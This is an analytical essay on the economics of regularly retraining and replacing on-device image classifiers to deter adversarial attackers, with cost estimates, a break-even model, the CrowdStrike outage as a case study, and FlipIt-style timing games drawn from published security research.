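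Reducing flips with focal distillation may make a model easier to attack. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) took seven image classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples and treated replacing one with another as an update. When they applied focal distillation to ten such updates, flips fell, but the error rate on attacked images rose by an average of 15 percentage points, probably in large part because the extra training used only ordinary images. When they also used adversarial examples and trained the new model to preserve the old model's correct answers on attacked images, that error rate rose by only 0.29 points. They made new adversarial examples for each model, so the experiment measures how easily an attacker can start again and provides little evidence about s.

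### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software detects attacks on computers, and the company frequently sends it small updates so that it recognises new threats. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows machines around the world. The update was a file of detection settings rather than a classifier, but CrowdStrike had the same reason to ship updates quickly as a company that rotates its models.

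According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the update extended a feature introduced that February. The update contained 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines expected 20. The program that checked each file before release also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Testing missed the mismatch too, because no test had covered a specific value in the last field. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its data and crashed the operating system.

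CrowdStrike had tested the feature thoroughly when it was new. The trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels reported that the company released the July files because it trusted those tests, the checking program and the success of earlier updates. This habit is natural for a company that ships often, because each uneventful release makes the next full test seem less necessary. Loading the file on a few ordinary Windows machines first would probably have revealed the fault.

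Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Even a one-in-a-million chance of a $5.4 billion loss adds $5,400 to the expected cost of each release.

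An image filter inside a messaging app could not do that much harm. At worst it might crash the app or blur every picture. A retrained model is also unlikely to fail as CrowdStrike's file did if its file keeps the same format and number of inputs and outputs. The risk is greater if the company changes the file's format or protection with every release, the change that would most raise the re-attack cost (K). Each new format needs new code to read it, and that code can contain this sort of mismatch.

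### When a regulator must approve changes

Some companies also need permission to change a model. In the United States, a significant change to an approved medical device may require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration, which can take months. A delay that long would rule out frequent rotation for an app that diagnoses skin conditions, for example.

Congress created a way round this in 2022, and the FDA finalised guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

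Such a plan could cover retraining with new data, or perhaps just a new seed. It removes most of the waiting but very little of the testing, because each version still has to pass the tests that the plan sets out. A manufacturer that changes something else needs a new review.

### What different kinds of release buy

The cheapest rotation is to retrain on the same data with a new seed. This needs no new labels, and the attacker faces different weights. Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests this can spoil some attacks. But it doesn't improve ordinary accuracy or make the new model harder to attack than the old one.

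New data costs more, but it can also make the model more accurate. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training data, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, and there were fewer flips between the old and new models than between two models trained on identical data. The company can also add recent attacks to the training set. Much of this work is worth doing for accuracy alone, so only part of its cost should be counted toward rotation.

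Continuing to train the old model saves computing and can reduce flips. FireEye got its lower flip rate by adding to the existing model instead of rebuilding it. But continued training is probably the weakest form of rotation against someone who already has working adversarial examples, for the reasons given above.

The most ambitious releases make the model more robust, meaning harder to fool even for an attacker who has its weights. This raises K instead of only making the attacker incur it again. But robustness doesn't improve evenly. Angioni and colleagues found that after a classifier was replaced with a more robust one, attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of test images on which they had previously failed.

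### Is a robust model worth its price?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build robust models, because robust training can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their cost model compares the errors of the two kinds of classifier. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as any other input. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

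(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *z*

The left side is the normal model's error rate, including successful attacks, and the right side is the robust model's. This simplifies to *z* = *A* × *p*. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Any remaining benefit must then cover the cost of robust training.

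Real robust models don't come close to that. One of the robust classifiers that Angioni and colleagues used got 12.89% of ordinary images wrong and 40.65% of attacked ones. Ordinary further training cut the error rate on ordinary images to 5.35% but raised it on attacked images to 84.05%. Compared with the further-trained version, the robust one gets 7.54 percentage points more ordinary images wrong but stops 43.4 points more attacks. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust version is the better choice only if a successful attack does more than about 17 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may be true of malware or credit-card fraud, but probably not of unwanted advertising.

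Raff and colleagues' estimate of the computing cost looks high for a small classifier. Angioni and colleagues used a faster method that makes each adversarial example in a single step, which should roughly double the computing for each round of training. They say it gives results similar to the slower standard method's. For a filter that makes 100 million decisions a day, the 7.54-point loss of accuracy would mean about 7.5 million extra mistakes a day, which matters far more than the computing cost.

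Raff and colleagues consider attacks with full knowledge of a model impractical in most businesses, because the attacker would first have to break into the company. On-device classifiers are one exception, since an attacker who already has the model on a phone doesn't need to break in. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus product whose list of trusted files attackers could recover from the software and use to disguise malware. Even so, they list regular retraining among the alternatives to robustness, and call a quarterly schedule a slow way of making attacks expire.

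### A sample budget

The table below shows the estimated cost of one release of a small image filter used on 10 million phones. The estimates assume $526 for one full training run, 50,000 new labels at four cents each when the data changes, and labour at $100 an hour. Testing takes 100 hours for a release with a new seed and 150 hours for the other releases. The file is 10 megabytes and delivery costs one cent per gigabyte. The hours, the delivery price and the $5,000 for bad releases are guesses.

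| Part | New seed, same data | New data, fast robust training | New data, robust training at 100 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Computing | $530 | $1,050 | $52,600 |
| Testing | $10,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Distribution | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost of a bad release | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $16,530 | $24,050 | $75,600 |

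Computing makes up 3% of the cost of the cheapest release and 70% of the most expensive, so it is a minor expense for ordinary retraining but not for the costliest kind of robust training. Testing is the largest item in the first two columns. Distribution costs grow with the number of phones and the size of the file, and a company with a billion users would pay $100,000 at the same price. Sending only the changes would save little after full retraining, because nearly every weight is different. None of this spending protects phones that install the update late.

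The cheapest release costs about 20 to 80 times the $200 to $800 estimated earlier for repeating a simple digital attack. So the third statement of the economic objection, that a release costs the company a lot, seems right, though mainly because of testing rather than retraining.

### What AI makes cheaper

AI has already cut the price of labels, as the CLIP project's budget shows. The project also found it could keep most of the benefit with fewer judgments. Training has been getting cheaper for longer, largely because of better chips and software. The original GPT-2 took 168 hours to train in 2019, while an equivalent model took about three hours in early 2026.

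AI agents should also reduce the labour of testing. An agent can start the training runs, compare the two versions, group their disagreements and write new tests for the ones that look serious. None of the sources above measured how much this saves on a whole release. If agents removed 90% of the testing labour, the cheapest release in the table would cost $7,530 instead of $16,530.

The attacker would save proportionally more. If a re-attack costs $500, almost all of it labour, the same 90% saving would reduce it to $50. The release would then cost about 150 times as much as the attack, up from 33 times. Agents help both sides, but much of the defender's cost is not labour. A cheaper test does not make the download smaller or a bad release less damaging, though a better test would make a bad release less likely. A regulator may still want to see the evidence, and someone at the company has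 to take responsibility for what the filter blocks.

An agent also can't do much to shorten the time it takes to see how a new version behaves in use. A careful company sends an update to a small share of phones and watches for trouble before sending it to the rest. If it watches for three days, an attacker whose phone is in the first group has three days to work on the new version before most phones receive it.

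## How often must a model be replaced before attacking it stops paying?

Attacking an on-device classifier stops paying when the company replaces it before the attacker has earned back the cost of beating it. The break-even model below calculates how short the interval between releases must be, and how much each release can cost before rotation wastes the company's money. The model is simplified and doesn't come from a published source, though parts of it resemble published models.

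Answering this question requires three new quantities. T is the number of days between releases, v is what a fully working attack earns the attacker per day, and L is what that attack costs the company per day. The release cost (R), re-attack cost (K), attack delay (d) and survival share (s) keep their earlier meanings.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose the company ships a new version today and the next one in T days. A share s of the old attack's value survives, so an attacker who does nothing still earns s × v a day. Reworking the attack costs K and takes d days. After that the attacker earns the full v a day until the next release, so reworking adds (1 − s) × v a day for T − d days. It is worth doing only if

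(1 − s) × v × (T − d) > K

Solving for T gives the deterrence interval (T*), the time between releases below which re-attacking costs the attacker more than it earns:

T* = d + K / ((1 − s) × v)

The fraction is the number of days the attacker needs to earn back K once the attack works. So the company can replace the model after the attack starts working, as long as it does so before the attacker has earned back K.

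A high survival share makes T* longer, but this does not necessarily help the defender. The attacker has less reason to rework the attack because the old one still earns money.

### The company's calculation

Without rotation, the company loses L a day. If the attacker reworks the attack after every release regardless of profit, each release cuts the loss to s × L for d days, and then the full loss returns. Rotation therefore pays only if

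R < (1 − s) × L × d

All the company buys from such an attacker is delay. Shipping less often doesn't change this condition, because each release still buys d days.

If the attacker gives up when reworking stops paying, the company can ship just often enough to stay below T*. Each release then saves (1 − s) × L a day for the whole interval, so rotation pays if R is less than (1 − s) × L × T*. Substituting the formula for T* gives

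R < (1 − s) × L × d + (L / v) × K

The added term is the attacker's cost, K, multiplied by the ratio of the company's loss to the attacker's gain. If an attack costs the company $5 for every $1 it earns the attacker, each dollar of K justifies spending $5 on a release. The survival share, s, drops out of this term because raising it lengthens T* in the same proportion as it reduces the daily saving.

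The economic objection to rotation compares R with K. That comparison is enough if an attacker can rework the attack instantly (d = 0) and earns exactly what the company loses (L = v). The condition then becomes R < K, so a release would have to cost less than a re-attack, which seems hopeless given the costs estimated in the two preceding sections. But neither assumption is generally true. An attack takes some time, and a spammer who earns a few cents from a message may cost the company far more in complaints and lost users.

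### A worked example

Suppose L is $10,000 a day, v is $2,000 a day, K is $1,000, d is two days, and nothing survives an update (s = 0). The attacker needs two days to rework the attack and another half day to earn back the $1,000, so T* is 2.5 days. Rotation loses money if the cost of a release, R, exceeds $10,000 × 2 + 5 × $1,000 = $25,000.

A $50,000 release fails this test because shipping one every 2.5 days would cost $20,000 a day to prevent a loss of $10,000 a day. At the same rate, a $5,000 release would cost $2,000 a day and leave the company $8,000 a day better off.

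If automation cuts K to $100 and d to 0.1 days, T* falls to 0.15 days (3.6 hours) and the ceiling falls to $1,500, so the $5,000 release no longer pays. The table shows the two effects separately and adds a case in which half of the old attack survives.

| Change to the example | T* | Ceiling on R if the attacker persists | Ceiling on R if the attacker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 days | $20,000 | $25,000 |
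| K falls to $100 | 2.05 days | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| d falls to 0.1 day | 0.6 days | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| K and d both fall | 0.15 days | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| s rises to 0.5 | 3 days | $10,000 | $15,000 |

In this example, the attacker's speed matters much more than their costs. Cutting K by 90% lowers the ceiling by less than a fifth, while cutting d by 95% lowers it by about three quarters. The $5,000 release stays below the ceiling after either change alone, but not after both.

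The estimates from the preceding sections were $200 to $800 for K and $16,530 for the cheapest release. With the example's other values, the ceiling would be between $21,000 and $24,000, so the release would pay despite costing far more than the re-attack. This result assumes a two-day delay, but nobody has measured d for a deployed classifier. If the attacker starts at once and finishes in eight hours at a cost of $800, the ceiling is about $7,300, and the $16,530 release would not pay.

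An interval of 2.5 days would also leave no time for even a three-day trial on a small share of phones.

### A more expensive release can be the better buy

The company pays R / T* per day to deter an attacker. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) introduces the term "price of deterrence" for a similar quantity, the effort at which a system becomes so hard to break into that a rational attacker doesn't try. Whether the company should pay R / T* depends on L.

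Suppose the company can also make a $20,000 release that changes the file's protection as well as the weights, raising d to ten days and K to $8,000. T* becomes 14 days. Deterrence then costs about $1,430 a day, compared with $2,000 a day using the $5,000 release, because the company needs far fewer releases.

Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, studied this kind of choice for a defender who switches a system among several configurations. Attack times vary by configuration, and costs vary by switch. Longer attack times and higher switching costs both favour switching less often. In their simulations, a defender who adjusted the interval and the choice of configuration together did better than one who used the same interval for every configuration. A company that rotates its classifier could likewise keep a well-protected version in use for longer than an ordinary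 retrained one.

### The company has to guess

The company knows R fairly well but has to estimate v, K and d. Errors in these estimates may not cost it much if releases are cheap. In the original example, suppose the attacker actually earns $4,000 a day, so that T* is 2.25 days rather than 2.5. A company that ships every 2.5 days no longer deters the attacker, but the attack works for only the last half day of each version. If a release costs $5,000, rotation still leaves the company $6,000 a day better off, rather than $8,000.

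If a release costs $22,000, the same mistake turns a gain into a loss. The company gains $3,000 per release if the attacker gives up and loses $2,000 if not. For any release that costs between $20,000 and $25,000, the attacker's motives determine whether the company gains or loses money.

The delay probably also varies from one version to the next. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) models a defender who replaces keys or passwords while an attacker needs a random amount of time to break each one. In the paper's main model, attacking costs nothing and the attacker always starts again at once. If the delay is fixed and losses grow steadily over time, the model gives the same condition as above for a persistent attacker.

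Random delays make a profit-seeking attacker harder to deter. Suppose the delay still averages two days but follows an exponential distribution, so some attacks take an hour and others a week. The attacker now breaks even when the defender replaces the model about every 1.6 days, instead of every 2.5, because attacks that succeed early have longer to earn money. Deterrence then pays only if each release costs less than about $16,000.

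But the company can still benefit from releases that cost between $16,000 and $20,000 if it ships them less often and lets the attacker try. If the interval between releases is long enough, each one gives nearly two days of protection on average. At $18,000 a release, deterrence would cost $11,250 a day to prevent a loss of $10,000 a day, while weekly releases would leave the company about $200 a day better off.

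Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, found a similar middle ground. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Their defender decides how much to spend on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing the system after a break-in, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. If we hold the speed of repair fixed, deterrence is the best choice when the cost of raising the defender's discovery rate by one unit is no more than

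(L × c) / (2 × v × r)

where c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort and r is how productive that effort is. As in the rotation model, the defender should spend more on deterrence when its own stakes are large compared with the attacker's and when attacking is expensive.

In one of their numerical examples, the defender spends money on both discovery and repair. This doesn't deter the attacker, but it lowers the chance of a break-in from one half to one third. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that a defence can be worth buying even if attacks continue.

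Zheng and colleagues also point out that the defender learns the delay only when an attack arrives before the next update. A company that ships every day learns only that reworking an attack takes more than a day. The defender can infer from one interval what would have happened at any shorter one, so the paper's learning method keeps trying the longest interval not yet ruled out. A company new to rotation therefore has reason to start with long intervals, although these leave users exposed while it learns.

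The break-even model also assumes that releases come at regular intervals. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that regular intervals are a best response when the attacker's waiting times are independent and drawn from the same distribution. Regular intervals are also common in practice, and *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) cites Microsoft's and Oracle's security updates as examples.

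### Attackers can pay for speed

So far K and d have been fixed, but an attacker who faces faster releases can hire more people or run more AI agents. Suppose the attacker in the original example can halve the delay to one day by spending $2,000 instead of $1,000. With a release every 2.4 days, the cheaper method would lose $200 per version, while the faster one would earn $2,800, for a profit of $800. To deter this attacker, the company has to release a new version at least every two days.

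The relevant T* is therefore the shortest across all the methods available to the attacker. Majumdar and Chavan found a related effect in their model, where an attacker who has not yet given up may respond to better defences by working harder at first.

### Attackers who share one extraction

One person can extract a new version and give or sell the results to others. The attackers' earnings add up, but the group pays most of K only once. If ten attackers each earn $2,000 a day and split the $1,000 equally, each recovers their $100 share in 0.05 days. T* falls from 2.5 days to 2.05, and it approaches d as the number of attackers grows.

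Attackers commonly share tools in other kinds of cybercrime. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) write in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers (those who attack many low-value targets rather than a few valuable ones) seldom build their own tools. These attackers mostly take tools from a common pool, and some rent them on underground markets.

Some costs are hard to share. Each attacker may need a separate account, or have to deliver altered files to different victims. If each attacker must pay $400 of the $1,000 separately, the group of ten has a T* of 2.23 days, and sharing the rest among more attackers cannot bring it below 2.2. A commercial seller also collects only part of what the buyers earn. If it charges the ten buyers a fifth of their earnings, it takes in $4,000 a day, and a release every 2.25 days is enough to make the business unprofitable.

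More attackers also do more harm, which gives the company more reason to rotate its model. If each of the ten costs the company $10,000 a day, L is $100,000, and the ceiling on R rises to $205,000. Of that, $200,000 comes from delay and $5,000 from deterrence. Pooling makes attackers harder to deter, but it doesn't make rotation less worthwhile if the company's losses add up across attackers.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

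Some people break classifiers for fun, for research or on principle. Allodi and colleagues note that an attacker's reward can be "kudos on hacker forums" rather than money. The model can include this by treating v as the value the attacker places on success, but the company cannot estimate that value, so it is safer to assume that such an attacker will persist.

In the original example, this lowers the ceiling from $25,000 to $20,000, so a $5,000 release still pays. In the automated example, it lowers the ceiling from $1,500 to $1,000.

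The greater danger is a hobbyist who publishes each new attack for free. Others can then use it without paying for their own extraction, so even those who care only about money have a K close to zero and a T* close to d. One such hobbyist can therefore undo the deterrence of everyone else. For a popular classifier, the condition for persistent attackers, R < (1 − s) × L × d, is probably the better basis for planning.

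### Do attackers really wait until the old attack stops earning?

The model assumes that attackers compare the cost of new work with what they already earn. Some evidence for this comes from ordinary software. Allodi and colleagues assume that building a new exploit (a working way to use a software flaw) has a large fixed cost, while the old exploit's earnings fade as people update their computers. A rational attacker then puts off building the new exploit until the old one earns too little.

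They tested this with about two million records of attacks detected by the security company Symantec. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. An earlier study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it. The rate of new exploits depended on how often the software changed, not simply on elapsed time. Attackers seem to do new work mainly when an update forces them to.

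In the 2021 data, mass attackers generally used only one exploit per software version, but they used two for Internet Explorer 7. The code for the second was essentially a rearrangement of the first, so it took almost no work to make. A retrained model in the same file format may be similarly easy to attack again. The long waits in these data are therefore evidence that costs matter, but not that classifier attackers will wait for years.

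Slow updating explains part of the delay. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that patching 90% of vulnerable computers could take more than six months. If phones installed new classifiers at a constant rate that reached 90% in six months, only about 3% would have the new version after 2.5 days. An attacker could keep attacking the phones that still had the old one. Automatic model downloads can be much faster, but T* is of little use unless most phones install each version well before the next one ships.

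### Survival over several updates

The formula for T* includes only what the attacker earns before the next release. If part of the reworked attack still works after later updates, the attacker has longer to earn back K.

Suppose s is 0.5, T* is three days, and each update removes half of the attack's remaining value. An attacker who starts with nothing spends $1,000 and earns $2,000 on the last day of the first version. The same attack then earns $3,000 during the second version, $1,500 during the third, and so on. The total is $8,000, so releasing a new version every three days would not deter an attacker who plans ahead.

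Faster releases can still make this attacker skip versions. When releases are just under two days apart, reworking the attack for every second version becomes more profitable than reworking it for every one. Each reworked attack is ready as the next version ships, so it works at half strength during that version and a quarter during the one after. The company therefore avoids an average of 62.5% of its $20,000 loss per version, which puts the ceiling on R at about $12,500, compared with $15,000 in the simple model.

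The simple model is more accurate when the same part of an attack survives every replacement, as the trick with invisible characters might, because the attacker can always reuse that part.

### Attackers who switch to something else

Raff and colleagues argue that many attackers can reach their goal more easily without fooling a model. Someone who can tamper with a medical scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead. Malware authors can disguise their files with standard packing tools rather than design adversarial examples.

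An alternative like this has the same effect on the break-even model as a survival share. Suppose a spammer can always use a cruder trick that earns half as much, does half as much harm, and works equally well after the classifier is replaced. Reworking the better attack then adds only $1,000 a day to the spammer's earnings, so T* rises to three days. But rotation now prevents only $5,000 of harm a day, and the ceiling on R is $15,000, as when s is 0.5. If the cruder trick does as much harm as the original attack, rotation prevents no harm.

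The attacker may also move to another company's classifier. The first company then gets the full benefit of rotation, while someone else suffers the harm.

### When is defending a classifier worthwhile at all?

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) asks a similar question about robust models. In its game, the defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist adversarial examples, while the attacker chooses whether to attack. They choose simultaneously and only once. As before, the robust model is worth its lower accuracy only if enough inputs are attacks.

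Let Δacc be the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, and Δrob the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If both models cost the same to run and all mistakes are equally harmful, the defender should keep the ordinary model when the share of inputs that the attacker can alter is no more than

Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published results on the CIFAR-10 image collection. In one case, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the threshold was about 17%. For another set of models, it was about 10%. They think a realistic share is much lower, perhaps as low as 1%, in which case the company should not use the robust model even if the attacker always attacks.

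The break-even rule from Raff and colleagues, *z* = *A* × *p*, is a special case of this condition, based on simpler assumptions about how often attacks succeed. The general condition can use measured results instead. For the robust classifier that Angioni and colleagues tested, the threshold is about 15%.

Unlike switching to a robust model, rotation doesn't require giving up accuracy, because a model retrained with a new seed can be just as accurate as the old one. Rotation is therefore worthwhile if attacks do enough harm per day to justify the cost of the releases, even if they make up a small share of inputs. A company with 1% attacked inputs might sensibly reject a robust model and still replace its ordinary model often.

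The two models also differ in how they treat the attacker's costs. Samsinger and colleagues divide them into initial costs, such as stealing the model, and ongoing costs for each adversarial example. The attacker pays the initial costs whether or not they attack, so these costs don't affect the decision. Attacking is worthwhile only if the success rate exceeds a threshold. If failed attacks carry no penalty, the threshold is the cost of making one adversarial example divided by the reward for a successful one.

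Suppose an altered message costs a tenth of a cent to make and earns ten cents if it gets through. Attacking is then profitable if more than 1% of messages get through. Samsinger and colleagues expect thresholds this low to be typical and conclude that a rational attacker will nearly always attack.

Rotation makes the attacker pay part of the initial cost again for every version. If K is $1,000 and the attacker can send 10,000 messages before the next release, K adds ten cents to the cost of each message, and the attack loses money even if every message gets through. If the attacker can send a million messages in that time, K adds only a tenth of a cent to each, and the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. Frequent releases therefore deter small operations much more than large ones, unless the company also limits how many messages each account can send.

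A follow-up, *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), measured the computing costs for attacker and defender, using three model designs, two training methods and four kinds of attack. It found that cheap attacks can be worthwhile, even ones that other researchers had dismissed as impractical. One example is a single alteration that works on many pictures. An attacker who uses it has less to recompute after each release, which lowers K. If the alteration also fools the next version, s rises too.

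## What happens when each side chooses how often to move?

The break-even model treats the company's release schedule as fixed and predicts whether the attacker will keep up with it. But the company may release models less often once attacks stop, and the attacker may then come back. Game theory studies choices that depend on each other like this. The best-known game about timing in computer security is FlipIt, which RSA's research laboratory proposed in 2012 in response to an attack on RSA itself, according to Zheng and colleagues.

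In *FLIPIT* (2012), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues describe two players who compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a computer. Each has a button and a light. Pressing the button costs a fixed amount and puts that player in control. The light then flashes only if the other player was in control before the press. Neither player can see when the other moves, so a player has to press the button to find out who was in control. A player's score is the fraction of time spent in control minus the average cost of moves.

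In rotation, the company, as defender, moves by releasing a new version, and the attacker moves by extracting it and reworking the attack. The company is in control while no attack works on the current version. Let *r* be the release cost measured in days of the company's losses (R / L), and *k* the re-attack cost measured in days of the attacker's earnings (K / v). In the earlier example, a $5,000 release and losses of $10,000 a day make *r* half a day. A $1,000 re-attack and earnings of $2,000 a day make *k* half a day too. A score of 1 would mean complete protection for free, and 0 means the company is no better off than if it never replaced the model.

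### Moving at regular intervals

Suppose both players move at regular intervals, each from a random starting point. If the defender moves every day and the attacker every ten days, the attacker takes control once every ten days and keeps it until the defender's next move, which comes half a day later on average. The attacker is therefore in control 5% of the time. In general, the slower player's share of control is that player's rate of moving divided by twice the faster player's rate.

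Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a pair of rates at which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the defender's moves are cheaper (*r* < *k*), the numbers of moves per day are

defender: 1 / (2*k*)

attacker: *r* / (2*k*²)

The attacker's share is its rate divided by twice the defender's, or *r* / (2*k*). The defender has the rest, spends *r* / (2*k*) on moves, and nets 1 − *r* / *k*. If the defender's moves cost more, the same formulas apply with the players swapped. The table shows three cases in which *k* is half a day.

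| Release cost | Compared with attacker's cost, in days | Defender moves every | Attacker moves every | Defender's share of control | Defender's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | One tenth | 1 day | 10 days | 95% | 0.9 |
| $5,000 | Equal | 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 0 |
| $50,000 | Ten times | 100 days | 10 days | 5% | 0 |

The player whose moves cost more moves less often and always nets zero. Each of their moves falls at a random point in the interval between two of the faster player's moves, so it gives them control for half that interval on average. If that control were worth more than the move costs, the slower player would move more often, and if it were worth less, they would stop. Both players therefore keep moving at different rates only if the control is worth exactly what the slower player's move costs, which leaves the slower player with no net gain.

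This makes rotation look like a bad choice. The cheapest release of the small image filter would cost $16,530, or 1.65 days of losses at $10,000 a day. A re-attack would cost $200 to $800, or 0.1 to 0.4 days of earnings. Measured in days, the company's moves cost about 4 to 17 times as much as the attacker's, so the company would be in control only 3% to 12% of the time and would gain nothing.

### Making the attacker give up

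A defender can also move often enough to make attacking unprofitable. An attacker who moves blindly gains control for at most half an interval per move on average. If half an interval is shorter than *k*, each move loses money, so the defender can deter this attacker by moving more than 1 / (2*k*) times a day.

An attacker who sees each release can move immediately afterwards and keep control until the next one. The defender must then move more than 1 / *k* times a day, twice as often as against a blind attacker. If *k* is half a day, the interval between releases must be under a day against a blind attacker and under half a day against one who sees releases.

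Public updates put the attacker in this stronger position, because each new version arrives on the attacker's own phone. The longest interval between updates that deters the attacker is *k* days, or K / v. This equals the deterrence interval (T*) from the break-even model when there is no attack delay and nothing survives an update.

Releases that are slightly too slow don't deter an attacker who can respond instantly, so a company that ships a $5,000 release every 0.6 days spends $8,333 a day and gets no protection. If it ships slightly more often than every half day, the attacker gives up, but the releases cost more than the $10,000 a day they save. If each release cost $500, the faster schedule would cost about $1,000 a day and leave the company about $9,000 a day better off.

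Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their moves require few resources. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives the example of a virtual machine (a simulated computer), which an operator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. A company can't protect a classifier by restoring an old version, because anyone who kept an attack on that version could use it again.

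In Van Dijk and colleagues' analysis, a defender can also benefit from announcing a rate of moves in advance and sticking to it, while keeping the exact times secret. By moving just over 1 / (2*k*) times a day, this defender deters the attacker and nets almost 1 − *r* / (2*k*). With equal costs, that is 0.5 instead of zero. Deterrence is the defender's best choice until their moves cost about 1.9 times as much as the attacker's. Without the commitment, the defender would be tempted to slow down as soon as the attacks stopped.

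### Does random timing help?

If a defender moves at regular intervals, an attacker who learns when the last move happened can predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the defender move at random times instead, with the same chance of moving at every moment, however long ago the last move was. Knowing about past moves then doesn't help the attacker predict the next one.

They tested this against an attacker who learns the time of the defender's last move only by making a move. With equal costs, the defender nets about 0.13. If the defender's moves cost a quarter as much as the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender nets 0.75. If they cost ten times as much, the defender nets only about 0.0125 by the paper's formula. In simulations, defenders did 15% to 140% better when they waited a fixed time after each move before starting the random wait.

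Bowers and colleagues apply the same idea to passwords. They recommend resetting them at random intervals instead of following the common 90-day rule.

These gains depend on the attacker having to spend resources to learn when the defender last moved. Someone with a phone can check for a new model with almost no effort. If they can also attack it instantly, they are in control for the whole of every interval. Random timing then gives the company no extra protection, and the company can deter the attacker only if the average interval is shorter than *k*. Random timing might stop attackers from having people ready on release day, but not from running software that watches for updates.

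Random timing can even leave a company worse off if attacks take time to prepare. Suppose every attack takes two days. A company that ships every two days replaces each version just as the attack on it is ready. If it alternates between intervals of one day and three days, it ships the same number of releases, but an attack works for one day in every four.

Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013), in *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, prove a more general version of this. In their game, the attacker sees every defensive move and needs a random amount of time to respond. If the defender should move at all, it does best by moving at regular intervals. This result is more relevant to visible classifier updates than the advice about passwords is.

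### Where FlipIt doesn't fit

FlipIt assumes that the attacker takes control instantly, that control is worth the same to both players, and that each defensive move removes the attacker completely. All three assumptions are doubtful for on-device classifiers.

Under these assumptions, the economic objection to rotation is correct. To deter an attacker who sees each release, the company must spend a fraction *r* / *k* of what it protects, so deterrence is worthwhile only if *r* is less than *k*. With equal stakes, R must be less than K, which is also the break-even condition when there is no attack delay and L equals v.

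The analysis also covers unequal stakes, because *r* and *k* measure each side's costs in days of its own losses or earnings. The condition then becomes R < (L / v) × K. Under this condition, a release of the image filter can cost at most $1,000 to $4,000, so the $16,530 release pays off only because of the assumed two-day delay.

*Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) also objects to the assumption that moves are hidden. It calls the idea that attackers don't know which computers they control "largely flawed", and considers it unrealistic to assume that defenders know nothing about the state of their own systems. The first criticism is clearly right for on-device models, since an attacker can test an altered image on their own phone. The second is partly right, since the company may at least notice a wave of spam.

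### When attacks take time

*Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) drops the assumptions that defensive moves are hidden and attacks are instant. In its model, the attacker knows when the defender moves, an attack takes a random amount of time, and a defensive move interrupts any attack in progress. If the defender moves at regular intervals, the attacker should either attack immediately after each move or never attack, because starting later leaves less time to profit.

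Their results also apply to the earlier example with random delays, where the attacker gives up if releases are less than about 1.6 days apart. If a release costs $5,000 and the company expects attacks to continue, it minimises its total costs by releasing about every 1.9 days. The attacker still makes a profit at that interval and continues, so neither side has a reason to change.

The company would be about $3,800 a day better off than without rotation. If it committed to releases just under 1.6 days apart, it would be about $6,900 a day better off, despite spending more on releases. A company that simply adjusts its schedule to the attacks it sees may therefore settle on a slightly slower and much less profitable pace.

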